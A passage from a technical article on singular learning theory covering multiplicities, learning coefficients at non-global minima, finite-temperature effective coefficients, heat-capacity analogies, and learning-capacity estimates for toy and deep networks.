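where ℓ + 1 is the number of narrow layers in the set Σ that also determines λ, and a is the integer between 1 and ℓ defined there. The two networks with a true output of zero illustrate it. With two inputs, ℓ = 2 and a = 2, so m = 1. With one input, ℓ = 2 and a = 1, so m = 2.

Suppose every layer has width 100 and the true map is zero. Then m is 1 with 2, 10 or 100 matrices, but 3 with 3 matrices and 10,001 with 200. The coefficient barely changes between 100 and 200 matrices, so the jump in m comes only from how evenly the sum of the layer widths divides by ℓ.

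For multiplicities this large, the log log n term is misleading on its own. With 200 matrices and n = 10⁶, it subtracts about 26,000 from a main term of about 35,000. But the constant in Aoyagi's expansion of the marginal likelihood contains a factor 1/(m − 1)!, which adds log (m − 1)!, or about 82,000, to the free energy. Other parts of the constant also depend on the model, so the terms that grow with n do not give a usable estimate of the free energy here.

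Lau and colleagues also computed m for the random deep linear networks in which they found that λ falls with depth. Most of these networks have m > 1, which they take as evidence that most are singular, since a regular model always has m = 1. A singular model can also have m = 1, as the three-parameter network does. The multiplicities they computed are global, and a particular trained network can have a different local multiplicity.

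### Models with multiplicity 1

At a smooth point of the optimal set where K rises quadratically in every direction off the set, m is 1 by the sum rule. Several results extend this to more degenerate models:

- Aoyagi shows that a deep linear network has m = 1 whenever the width of some layer equals the rank of the true map.
- Kurumadani studies models in which r parameters have a first-order effect on the log-likelihood and the other d − r have an effect only at order q. If the leading effects are linearly independent in every direction, then λ = ½(r + (d − r)/q) and m = 1. The coin mixture is an example if its two weights are fixed and equal, with r = 1, d = 2 and q = 2.
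- Drton and colleagues prove m = 1 for factor analysis, which explains the correlations between observed variables by a few hidden factors, when the true covariance matrix is generic.
- *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* covers neural networks with polynomial activations. It proves m = 1 if, at every parameter that computes the true function, the derivative of the map from weights to functions has the highest possible rank.

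The last condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an example from the same note, the network is b(ax)^q, with q a whole number of at least 2, and the true output is zero. K is proportional to b²a^(2q), so the candidates are 1/2 for b and 1/(2q) for a. They do not tie, so λ = 1/(2q) and m = 1, although the rank drops at the origin. With q = 1, the network is linear, the candidates tie, and m = 2.

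### Estimating m from samples

There appears to be no established method for estimating m from samples. Watanabe used WBIC to estimate λ when the true distribution is unknown, Imai's *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) introduces two consistent estimators of λ, and the estimator of Lau and colleagues also estimates λ. Known multiplicities come from algebra. Drton and colleagues use such multiplicities, together with λ, in the singular BIC, a criterion for choosing between singular models.

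In principle, one could estimate m by measuring the slope at several temperatures and plotting it against 1/log(nβ). The points would approach a line with gradient −(m − 1), and because m is an integer, a rough estimate of the gradient would be enough. For K = w1²w2² without sampling noise, the slopes at nβ = 10³ and 10⁶ differ by only 0.05. They give a gradient of about −0.68, which still rounds to the correct value of −1 and gives m = 2.

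Sampling noise makes the multiplicity's effect harder to detect. Lau and colleagues' expansion of the local WBIC includes a random variable U_n multiplied by √(λ log n/2), which is about 1.9 for λ = 1/2 and n = 10⁶. Changing m from 1 to 2 shifts the same WBIC by only about 1.2. Other finite-sample effects can also bend the curve, so a slope of 0.41 measured at one temperature could come from a coefficient of 0.5 with m = 2 or from a smaller coefficient with m = 1.

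## Does a minimum that is not global have a learning coefficient?

Every local minimum of an analytic loss has a learning coefficient, even if another parameter has lower loss. The volume definition applies to such a minimum without change. The free-energy definition needs a further condition, and the two definitions can give different values when it fails.

### The ball as a parameter space

The three-parameter network has no non-global minimum when the true output is zero, because wherever K is positive, moving b towards zero lowers it. A regression model with one parameter does have one:

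y = h(w)x + noise, with h(w) = 0.1 + w⁴ − w⁵.

Suppose x has mean zero and variance one, the noise is standard normal, w ranges from −2 to 2, and the true output is again zero. Then K = ½h(w)², which is zero only at w ≈ 1.07. K also has a local minimum at w = 0, where h is 0.1 and K is 0.005.

The global coefficient ignores this second minimum. Once the tolerance ε is below 0.005, every parameter with K ≤ ε lies near 1.07. K is quadratic there, so the global λ is 1/2. To give w = 0 a coefficient of its own, take the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 as the whole parameter space. In that space w = 0 is the best parameter, and its excess loss is

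K(w) − K(0) ≈ 0.1w⁴.

The volume of parameters near 0 whose excess loss is at most ε shrinks as ε^(1/4), so λ(0) = 1/4. This is lower than the global coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among only the globally optimal parameters.

The volume definition requires only that the loss be analytic. Hironaka's theorem applies to any non-negative analytic function, and K(w) − K(w*) is such a function in the ball whether or not the model at w* matches the true distribution. Lin's lemma on small neighbourhoods and the invariance under smooth changes of parameters also hold for the same reason.

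### Relatively finite variance

The free energy depends on the data as well as on the population loss. Let

f(x, w) = log p(x|w*) − log p(x|w)

be the log-likelihood ratio for one sample. Its mean under the true distribution is the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). The model has relatively finite variance in the ball if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every w in the ball,

E[f] ≥ c E[f²].

Aoyagi assumes this inequality and notes that all minimisers then give the same distribution. To see why, let w be another minimiser. The left side is zero, so E[f²] is zero as well, and f is zero for almost every x. The condition therefore requires that all minimisers in the ball give the same distribution, and that near them the second moment of f shrinks at least as fast as its mean.

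The second part bounds the sampling noise. The difference nL_n(w) − nL_n(w*) has mean nE[f] and standard deviation at most √(nE[f²]). Where nE[f] is of order one, the inequality limits the standard deviation to about 1/√c, however large n is.

If w* fits the truth exactly, the condition holds under the theory's usual technical assumptions. Then f is log q(x) − log p(x|w), and the mean of e^(−f) under q is the integral of p(x|w), which is 1. The excess loss, which is the mean of f, therefore equals the mean of f + e^(−f) − 1. This expression is about f²/2 when f is small, so the excess loss is about half the second moment of f.

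A non-global minimum never has this guarantee, because no parameter in the ball represents the truth, even if some distant parameter does. One has to check the condition, which is sometimes easy. Suppose that all minimisers in the ball give the same distribution and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction off the set of minimisers. The excess loss is then at least a constant times the squared distance from that set. The ratio f is zero on the set and changes smoothly, so its second moment is at most another constant times the squared distance, and the condition holds. It also holds in the regression example, where the mean of f is proportional to w⁴ near zero and the second moment to w⁸.

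For networks trained on real data the condition is unverified.

### A Gaussian model where the condition fails

Consider a Gaussian model in three dimensions with unit covariance and mean

(cos θ, sin θ, s),

and let the true mean be zero. The possible means form a cylinder around the truth. The loss is ½(1 + s²) plus a constant, so every parameter with s = 0 is a minimiser, and the excess loss is ½s². The volume definition gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

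The minimisers have equal loss but different distributions, because each angle θ puts the mean at a different point of a circle. The first part of the condition fails. With n samples, let R be √n times the length of the first two coordinates of the sample mean, and let φ be their direction. R is a random number that averages about 1.25 for every n. The empirical loss is

nL_n(θ, s) = A_n − √n R cos(θ − φ) + ½ns² − √n Zs,

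where A_n does not depend on the parameters and Z is a standard normal variable.

Integrate over the whole circle and over s. The integral over s contributes ½ log n, as in a regular model with one parameter. Around the best angle φ, the empirical loss nL_n rises as ½√n R(θ − φ)². This curvature grows as √n instead of n, so the range of likely angles has width n^(−1/4) and contributes ¼ log n. For the minimiser w* with θ = 0 and s = 0, the free energy is

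F_n = nL_n(w*) − √n R(1 − cos φ) + ¾ log n + a bounded random term.

The formula from singular learning theory predicts ½ log n and no term of order √n. At n = 10,000, ½ log n is 4.6 and ¾ log n is 6.9, while √n R is typically about 125. Measuring the loss relative to its value at the best parameter on the sample, instead of its value at w*, removes the √n R term but leaves ¾ log n.

The coefficient of log n still depends on the sample in a smaller neighbourhood. If θ covers only an arc around 0, the coefficient is ¾ when the best angle φ lies within the arc. Otherwise, the parameters near one end of the arc dominate the integral, and the coefficient is 1.

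The second part of the condition can fail even when the minimiser is unique. Let the mean be √(1 + θ⁴) (cos θ, sin θ) in two dimensions, with θ between −1 and 1 and the true mean again zero. The excess loss is ½θ⁴, so the volume exponent at θ = 0 is 1/4. But the mean moves sideways in proportion to θ, so the second moment of f is about θ², much larger than θ⁴. Noise of size √n θ balances nθ⁴ when θ is about n^(−1/6), so the likely parameters are about that far from zero. The free energy then contains a random term of order n^(1/3), and its log n term has coefficient ⅓ instead of ¼.

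In both models the volume exponent still describes the population loss correctly, but it no longer gives the complexity penalty of Bayesian learning.

### Loss against complexity

Where the condition holds, one can compare two minima A and B by their local free energies. *Patterning*, a 2026 paper by Wang and Murfet, writes the logarithm of the posterior odds of A over B as

n[L_n(B) − L_n(A)] + [λ(B) − λ(A)] log n + lower-order terms.

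*Patterning* follows Watanabe in calling this internal model selection, because the posterior concentrates in one region of a model over another, much as a statistician selects one model over another. The first term grows faster, so the posterior eventually concentrates near the minimum with the lower loss. Before that, it can concentrate near the other minimum if that minimum has a smaller learning coefficient.

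Suppose that A has a loss 0.01 higher than B, but a coefficient of 10 compared with 50. Ignoring noise and lower-order terms, the two are equally likely when

0.01n = 40 log n,

which gives n ≈ 43,000. At n = 10,000, A loses 100 through its worse fit and saves 368 through its smaller coefficient, so the posterior strongly favours A. At n = 100,000 it loses 1,000 and saves 461, and the posterior strongly favours B.

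The calculation uses population losses, but the posterior depends on empirical losses. If the difference in log-likelihood has standard deviation σ per sample, sampling noise changes n[L_n(A) − L_n(B)] by about σ√n. With σ = 0.5, noise of one standard deviation in either direction moves the crossover to about 32,500 or 55,500 samples.

Noise matters most when A and B have equal population losses. If they give the same distribution, the noise cancels and their coefficients determine which has more posterior mass. If they give different distributions, the noise is of order √n and eventually exceeds any difference of order log n, so the sample determines which has more posterior mass, whatever their coefficients are.

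Plotting the loss L of each minimum against its coefficient λ helps when there are more than two minima. For a given n, the posterior puts the most weight near the minimum with the smallest nL + λ log n, which always lies on the lower-left edge of the convex hull of the plotted points. As n grows, the favoured point moves along this edge towards lower loss and higher λ. A minimum above the edge can be favoured only because of terms that this comparison omits.

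### The critical points of a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this account on a network small enough for exact coefficients. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so there are 18 parameters. Each sample has a single non-zero input, chosen at random, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. "Superposition" means the network represents more inputs than it has hidden dimensions. It can do this because no two inputs are active at once.

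Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss is zero when k of the arrows end at the corners of a regular k-sided polygon of the right size, the others have length zero, and the biases take suitable values. They call such a parameter a k-gon. A plus sign marks a k-gon in which one input with a zero-length arrow has a bias of 1/12 instead of a negative bias, so the network outputs a small constant for that input.

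| Critical point | Loss | Theoretical λ | Estimated λ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon | 0.1111 | unknown | 5.3 (0.04) |
| 4⁺-gon | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon are local minima but not global, since the 6-gon has a lower loss. Their theoretical coefficients are half the number of directions in which the loss is quadratic. Around a 5-gon, four changes leave the output unchanged: a rotation of all the arrows, a small movement of the sixth arrow in either of two directions, and a change in the sixth bias while it stays negative. The loss is quadratic in the remaining 14 directions, so λ = 7. At the 6-gon and the 5⁺-gon, only the rotation is free, so λ = 17/2. Because the free directions do not change the output, these minima also have relatively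 finite variance in a small enough ball.

How small the ball must be depends on the sixth bias. At a 5-gon, the loss does not change while this bias is negative. If the bias becomes positive, with value t and the sixth arrow still at zero, the loss changes by t² − t/6, so it falls immediately and reaches its lowest value at t = 1/12, which is the 5⁺-gon. A ball around a 5-gon whose sixth bias is −0.01 must therefore have a radius of at most 0.01, or it will contain parameters with a lower loss than its centre.

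The most degenerate critical point is a dead network, in which all six biases are so negative that the output is always zero. Small changes to the parameters leave it at zero, so the loss is constant at 1/3 throughout a neighbourhood. The near-optimal volume is then the whole ball for every ε, and λ = 0. (Watanabe's theory sets this case aside, because the excess loss is identically zero.)

The standard 4-gon is harder to treat because its biases are exactly zero, where the ReLU switches between on and off, and the loss is not analytic there. For a network with four inputs, Chen and colleagues found the values 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, depending on the region from which one approaches the 4-gon. These values are not a learning coefficient under the volume definition, which assigns a single exponent to the whole neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues have only estimates for six inputs.

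The estimates come from random sampling around each critical point, with ten independent chains of 10,000 steps. At a non-global minimum, a chain can move to a region of lower loss. Chen and colleagues discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and adjusted the step size by hand to keep most chains. With uniform settings, some estimates were negative. Where exact values exist, the estimates are 6% to 17% too high. The estimate for the 5⁺-gon is also higher than the estimate for the 6-gon, although their exact coefficients are equal.

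### A predicted switch in the posterior

The exact values lead to a prediction. The 5-gon has the smaller coefficient and the 6-gon the lower loss, so the posterior should switch from one to the other at some sample size. The losses and coefficients alone put the switch at about 445 samples. Chen and colleagues added a constant for the prior, a standard normal distribution, which penalises the 6-gon for its longer arrows and larger biases. The condition for equal free energies is then

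0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

and the solution is n = 601. They treated the prior as the main contribution to the constant term, and said that the constant terms are not well understood.

To test the prediction, they sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each sample size. They sorted the posterior samples by the number of corners of the polygon enclosing the arrows and the number of positive biases. The most common shape changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at a sample size between 600 and 700, close to the prediction.

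The agreement has limits. At sample sizes below about 400, many posterior samples did not resemble any known critical point. At a sample size of 4,000, the chains rarely left the shape in which they had started, so the proportion of chains in each shape no longer reflected the posterior. The prediction also depends on the scale of the loss. The paper's printed Gaussian likelihood has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, but its printed loss does not. Including this factor in the loss would halve the difference in loss and move the predicted switch to a sample size of about 1,300.

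The calculation also assumes relatively finite variance for each region of parameter space that corresponds to a shape. This cannot hold for the whole 5-gon region, because the network can drop any one of the six inputs, and the six resulting versions have the same population loss and coefficient but compute different functions. At 600 samples, the empirical losses of two versions, multiplied by n, typically differ by about 6, compared with 9.6 for 1.5 log n. The data therefore strongly influence which input a typical 5-gon drops. The assumption does hold in a small ball around any one version.

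At every sample size, either the 5-gon or the 6-gon is more likely than the 5⁺-gon. The 5⁺-gon has the same coefficient as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so only the prior can make it more likely than the 6-gon, and that advantage disappears at about 200 samples. The 5-gon remains more likely than the 5⁺-gon up to about 1,600 samples. In a similar network with five inputs, the free-energy formula predicted that the 4⁺-gon would never dominate the posterior, even though its loss is lower than the 4-gon's, and the sampling results matched this prediction.

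Training by stochastic gradient descent need not follow the posterior. When Chen and colleagues trained the network this way, it paused near the same critical points, usually moving from higher loss and smaller estimated coefficients to lower loss and larger ones. Some runs moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, but none moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which is the clearest transition in the posterior. They conjecture that every transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior. The converse fails here, possibly because the path from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is too unlikely for gradient descent to find.

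### Uses in 2026

Two papers from 2026 use learning coefficients to compare minima whose losses are nearly equal. *Patterning* trains transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to classify sequences of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks that the brackets nest correctly, and the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Because the rules have the same training loss, the posterior odds between them depend only on their coefficients, according to the formula.

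Wang and Murfet used this to steer training. Reweighting the training examples changes the coefficient of each solution, so they chose weights that should raise the coefficient of the unwanted rule. The most useful examples were sequences that almost satisfied one of the rules. Retraining on the modified data changed the share of networks that learned each rule. *Patterning* presents this as evidence that gradient descent tends to find solutions with higher posterior probability, but describes the link as a hypothesis.

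*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* studies grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. The task is addition modulo a prime p, and the network has K hidden units that square their input. The memorising network has a high loss over all possible pairs of numbers, but the paper analyses the loss on a fixed training set, where both kinds of solution have a loss close to zero. It argues that the memorising solution has the higher coefficient, so the posterior gives more weight to the generalising one.

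For a solution in general position that fits the truth, the paper derives λ = K(3p − 1)/2, provided K is not too large. This is half the parameter count of 3pK, minus ½ for each hidden unit, because a unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the output. Special solutions that use fewer distinct hidden units can have a lower λ.

In grokking the coefficient falls, whereas in the toy model it mostly rose during training. The free-energy formula allows both. Each step in the toy model lowers the loss by enough to outweigh the added complexity, while in grokking the training loss is already near zero, so only the complexity term is left to reduce. The formula doesn't explain the long delay before generalisation, because it compares solutions without describing how training moves between them. The paper treats the delay as a separate question about optimisation and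 studies it by estimating the coefficient during training.

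## What does the coefficient look like at a finite sample size or temperature?

Every definition of the learning coefficient takes a limit as the tolerance ε goes to zero or the number of samples n goes to infinity. Experiments use a finite ε or n, where the same formulas give an effective learning coefficient, which can be far below λ(w*) even in a regular model. Some researchers treat the gap as estimation error, while others consider the effective coefficient more useful.

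### Two effective coefficients

Fix a neighbourhood B of w*, and let the normalised prior φ̄, the excess loss K = L(w) − L(w*) and the near-optimal volume V(ε) be as before. The volume slope is

λ_V(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε.

If V(ε) = cε^λ exactly, the slope of log V(ε) against log ε is λ at every ε. The ratio log V(ε) / log ε has the same limit as ε → 0, but it depends on c and converges slowly. For the three-parameter network with (a1, a2) in the unit disc and b between −1 and 1, V(ε) = 2√(2ε) − 2ε. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the ratio is 0.39 and the slope is 0.496. Both converge to 1/2. Hennick and De Baerdemacker remove the constant in a similar way, by defining the coefficient as the limit of log[V(aε)/V(ε)] / log a for a fixed a between 0 and 1. This quotient is the slope between the points at aε and ε on a plot of log V against log ε.

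The posterior value uses an average in place of a volume. Ignore sampling noise for the moment, and draw w from the posterior at inverse temperature β, with density proportional to exp(−nβK(w)) φ̄(w). Then

λ_P(nβ) = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)).

Only the product nβ matters here, so 10,000 samples at β = 0.1 give the same value as 1,000 samples at β = 1.

To see why this is a learning coefficient, write t = nβ and let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−tK) φ̄ over B. The derivative of −log Z(t) with respect to t is the posterior average of K. Multiplying it by t gives the derivative with respect to log t, so

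λ_P(t) = d(−log Z(t)) / d log t.

The posterior value is the slope of the free energy's complexity penalty against log(nβ). It tends to λ as nβ increases because the penalty grows as λ log(nβ).

It is also a smoothed version of the volume slope. Integration by parts gives Z(t) = t ∫ e^(−tε) V(ε) dε. The average of K in the posterior is ∫ ε e^(−tε) v(ε) dε divided by Z(t), where v is the derivative of V, and εv(ε) equals λ_V(ε)V(ε) by the definition of the slope. Hence

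λ_P(t) = ∫ λ_V(ε) V(ε) e^(−tε) dε / ∫ V(ε) e^(−tε) dε.

This is a weighted average of the volume slope over tolerances. Small tolerances have little weight because V(ε) is small, and large ones have little weight because the exponential is small. If V is proportional to ε^λ, the weights form a gamma distribution with mean (λ + 1)/t and standard deviation √(λ + 1)/t. With λ = 100 and t = nβ = 10,000, the posterior value averages the slope over tolerances near 0.01, give or take 10%. The tolerance 1/(nβ), which is 0.0001, is about a hundred times too small to represent this range.

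Sampling noise complicates this correspondence because it moves the minimum of the empirical loss slightly away from w*. In a regular model with d parameters that fits the truth at w*, the posterior is centred on that shifted minimum, which raises the expected value of nβ(E[L] − L(w*)) to (d/2)(1 + β). With the empirical loss L_n in place of L, the expected value is (d/2)(1 − β), which is zero at β = 1. Estimators based on L_n therefore use a small β, such as 1/log n, or take w* to be the minimum of L_n, in which case the value is d/2 at every β.

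### A quadratic minimum that looks quartic

Consider one parameter between −1 and 1 with

K = aw² + w⁴,

where a is small and positive. The loss is quadratic close enough to zero, so λ(0) = 1/2. The parameters with K ≤ ε form an interval from −w to w, where aw² + w⁴ = ε. The length of the interval is 2w, and differentiating gives

λ_V = (a + w²) / (2a + 4w²).

If w² is much larger than a, the slope is close to 1/4, the coefficient of a pure quartic. It approaches 1/2 only when w² is much smaller than a. At w² = a, where the quadratic and quartic terms are equal, the tolerance is ε = 2a² and the slope is 1/3.

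The posterior value changes in nearly the same way. For a = 0.01:

| nβ | Volume slope at ε = 1/(nβ) | Posterior value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

An estimate at nβ = 100 would suggest a degenerate minimum with coefficient 1/4, even though the second derivative at zero is positive. The crossover occurs around nβ = 1/(2a²), so reducing a from 0.01 to 0.001 moves it from 5,000 to 500,000.

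Effective coefficients also smooth out the jumps that λ makes when the truth changes. In the three-parameter network, for example, λ jumps from 1/2 to 1 when the true output changes from zero to c·x1. With the second truth, the zero function has excess loss c²/2. At tolerances well above c²/2, the two truths give almost the same set of near-optimal parameters, and the slope is near 1/2 for both. For c = 0.01, distinguishing the two truths requires nβ well above 20,000.

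*Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) takes a separate approach and estimates the order of vanishing directly. It distinguishes sloppy directions, in which the Fisher information is small but not zero, from dead directions, in which it vanishes at a definite rate. If K vanishes like s^(2k) along a path at distance s from the optimum, the Fisher information in that direction vanishes like s^(2(k−1)), and under suitable conditions the direction contributes 1/(2k) to λ. The slope of the Fisher information on a log-log plot therefore gives k without sampling a posterior. The crossover affects this method too. For a regression model with K = aw² + w⁴, the plot has slope 2 at distances well above √a, which indicates a quartic, and slope 0 well below it.

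### A regular model with most directions unresolved

With many parameters, the gap between the effective coefficient and its limit can be enormous. Take

K = ½(w1² + w2²/2² + w3²/3² + … + wd²/d²),

so that the i-th direction has curvature i⁻², and let each coordinate range from −1 to 1. All the curvatures are positive, so λ = d/2 at the origin, as in any regular model.

Without bounds, the posterior along direction i would have width i/√(nβ). If i is well below √(nβ), this width is much smaller than the allowed interval, so the data constrain the parameter along that direction, and the direction contributes about 1/2 to the coefficient. If i is well above √(nβ), the posterior along that direction is nearly the same as the prior, and the direction contributes only about nβ/(6i²).

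At nβ = 72,000 the boundary lies at i = 268, and counting 1/2 for each direction up to the boundary gives a coefficient of 134. Integrating each coordinate exactly gives about 128 for d = 1,000 and about 140 for d = 100,000. These values are well below the limits d/2, which are 500 and 50,000. The coefficient comes close to d/2 only when nβ is far above d² (10¹⁰ for the larger model).

A singular model with 280 quadratic directions and any number of completely free ones also has an effective coefficient of 140, so one measurement at nβ = 72,000 cannot distinguish it from the regular model with large d. A second measurement at four times that nβ can, because the singular model still gives 140 while the regular model gives about 280. The regular model's effective coefficient grows as 0.52√(nβ) until nβ approaches d², so its average excess loss falls as 1/√(nβ) rather than 1/(nβ).

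Many scientific models have a sloppy spectrum, with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each factor of ten contains ten curvatures, a tenfold increase in nβ resolves ten more directions and adds about 5 to the effective coefficient. The coefficient keeps rising, without leveling off, until nβ is large enough to resolve the smallest curvature.

The shape of the neighbourhood also affects the coefficient at a finite scale. With d = 1,000 and nβ = 72,000, replacing the cube with a Euclidean ball of radius 1 lowers the value from 128 to about 6. A typical point in this ball has coordinates of size about 0.03, so the prior already confines most directions more tightly than the data do. Doubling the side of the cube has the same effect as quadrupling nβ, and when d is large it doubles the effective coefficient.

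### The parallel with heat capacity

In statistical physics, a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The tempered posterior has the same form, with the excess loss K as the energy and T = 1/(nβ). If U is the average energy, the posterior value is U/T, while the heat capacity is dU/dT, the rate at which average energy increases with temperature.

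*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, a 2026 paper by Plummer, derives many such derivatives from one identity. The derivative of any posterior average with respect to β is the covariance of the averaged quantity with the log-likelihood. Applied to the loss itself, and without sampling noise, the identity gives a heat capacity of

C = t² Var(K) = λ_P − dλ_P / d log t,

where t = nβ. The heat capacity and the posterior value therefore agree wherever the posterior value does not change with temperature. In physics, the equipartition theorem assigns each quadratic degree of freedom an average energy of T/2, which corresponds to the 1/2 that each resolved quadratic direction contributes to λ. A quartic direction has average energy T/4 and contributes 1/4.

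The posterior value and the heat capacity can differ widely when a neighbourhood contains two competing minima. In the earlier example, minimum A has a loss 0.01 above that of B, but a coefficient of 10 compared with 50. At β = 1 and n = 10,000, the posterior is concentrated near A. Measured from the loss at B, the posterior value is 100 + 10 = 110, where the 100 comes from A's higher loss. The heat capacity is only 10, since a constant difference in loss does not affect the variance. Near n = 43,000, the posterior divides its weight equally between the two minima. The posterior value is then about 240 and the heat capacity about 37,000, far above the coefficient of either minimum. For larger n, both settle at 50. Physicists look for such peaks in heat capacity as signs of a phase transition.

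LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the sample size N itself as the inverse temperature. They define the learning capacity as −N² dU/dN, where U is now the average loss on a new observation. For large N, singular learning theory gives U as a constant plus λ/N, so the learning capacity tends to λ. (Their "learning coefficient" is 2λ.)

Their simplest example estimates the mean of a normal distribution under a normal prior. The prior is worth N0 observations, and each parameter's learning capacity is

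½ / (1 + N0/N)².

The corresponding slope of the free-energy penalty is ½ / (1 + N0/N). At N = N0, the coefficient is 1/8 and the slope is 1/4. Both approach 1/2 as N grows well beyond N0 and the data outweigh the prior. LaMont and Wiggins call the low values at small N "high-temperature freeze-out", by analogy with degrees of freedom that stop contributing to the heat capacity of a gas.

They also computed the learning capacity at N = 100 for a mixture of two exponential decays, which has three free parameters. When the data came from an equal mixture with decay rates 1 and 10, the learning capacity was 1.5, as in a regular model. When only the slower decay was present, it was 0.61, which they attribute to the model having only one effective parameter. The coin-mixture argument gives a global coefficient of 3/4 in this second case if the rates have a bounded range, so the limit would not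 be the 1/2 expected from one effective parameter. Other examples in the paper have learning capacities above half the parameter count at finite N.

Freeze-out can also occur at low temperature. Suppose the unknown mean must be an integer and each observation has variance 15. With far fewer than 15 observations, the standard error is much larger than the spacing between integers, so the learning capacity is about 1/2 per coordinate, as it would be if the mean could take any real value. As the number of observations grows well past 15, the posterior concentrates on one integer and the learning capacity falls to zero. The limit λ is also zero, because the correct integer alone has positive prior weight.

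In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2026), Plummer tries to extend the analogy to the singular fluctuation, another of Watanabe's quantities, which is defined at β = 1 from half the sum of the posterior variances of the log-likelihood at each data point. Plummer equates this sum with the variance of the total log-likelihood, which determines the heat capacity. The two generally differ because the data points' log-likelihoods are correlated under the posterior. For example, for the mean of a normal distribution with known variance and a flat prior, the sum of the variances tends to 1, while the variance of the total log-likelihood is 1/2.

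The experiments do not depend on that identity. One experiment fits a mixture of two normal distributions to 200 points drawn equally from components centred at −1 and 1, at seven inverse temperatures β between 0.25 and 2. The sum of variances, multiplied by β²/2, falls smoothly as β rises, and the posterior uncertainty about how many points belong to each component falls with it. This fluctuation measure therefore changes with temperature in a singular model without an abrupt transition, but it does not measure λ.

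### Learning capacity in deep networks

In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) estimated the quantity LaMont and Wiggins defined for networks trained in the usual way. For each architecture, they trained 100 networks at each of about 15 sample sizes, using four resampled data sets, five cross-validation splits and five random initialisations. They averaged the loss on held-out data and fitted a curve to the averages, because taking differences between neighbouring sample sizes would amplify the noise. The derivative of the curve gave the learning capacity.

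| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 units | MNIST digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 |
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 |
| ALLCNN | CIFAR-10 images | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 images | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |
| RNN | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 |

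A regular model's learning capacity is half its number of weights. For the Wide-ResNet, half the number of weights is about 149,000, and its learning capacity is about 4% of that.

The table gives values at the largest sample size. For most networks, the learning capacity rises steeply over intermediate sample sizes and levels off at both ends, but ALLCNN and the LSTM had not levelled off at the largest size. The main fit assumes an S-shaped curve, which explains part of this pattern, though the researchers report similar estimates from polynomial fits.

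The learning capacity depends on the data much as it does in the spectrum example. In one experiment, another network labelled Gaussian inputs whose covariance eigenvalues decayed exponentially. The learning capacity of the 78,902-weight network was 1,117 with the slowest decay and 70 with the fastest. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari also compared the learning capacity with an effective dimension from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error of randomised predictors. This dimension is the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to 1/(N − 1), similar to the count of curvatures above 1/(nβ) in the spectrum example. Across sample sizes, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.99 for the network with one hidden layer, but only 0.2, and not statistically significant, for LeNet.

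Each of these numbers describes a whole training procedure, which may reach a different region of parameter space whenever the data or the initialisation changes, so none of them is a local learning coefficient. If more data lets the networks learn something new, the resulting fall in loss also counts towards the learning capacity, even if the coefficient at each solution is small. Learning capacity is also only loosely related to performance. At a fixed sample size, its average rank correlation with test loss across models was 0.40 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and −0.03 on WikiText-2.

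### Temperature as resolution in language models

For a language model, a finite temperature may hide patterns in the data as well as directions in parameter space. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) define these patterns using a matrix that holds the probability of each continuation given each context. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into simple patterns, called modes, ordered by size. In the Pile, a large collection of text, one large mode links contexts such as "in order" and "in response" to the next word "to". If a context and its continuation occur only with each other, they form a mode whose size is the square root of their probability, so rare pairs give small modes.

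Dropping the small modes leaves a coarser version of the data distribution. Chen and Murfet ask whether an estimate of the local learning coefficient would change if one replaced the real distribution with this coarser one. They assume that, throughout the region being sampled, the replacement changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. They then run two sampling chains with the same random noise, one for each distribution, and bound how far the chains can drift apart. If the step size is constant, the two estimates differ with high probability by at most about

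nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

Here Q bounds how fast the loss changes with the parameters, M bounds how fast its gradient changes, and γ is the strength of the estimator's Gaussian pull towards w*.

Recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. These settings are far from the limit of large nβ. By the definition of the posterior value, an estimate of 20 at nβ = 10 means that the sampled parameters have an average loss 2 above that of w*. If Q and M are both 10, the bound is 5A + 20B, so B must be below 0.05 to guarantee a difference of less than 1.

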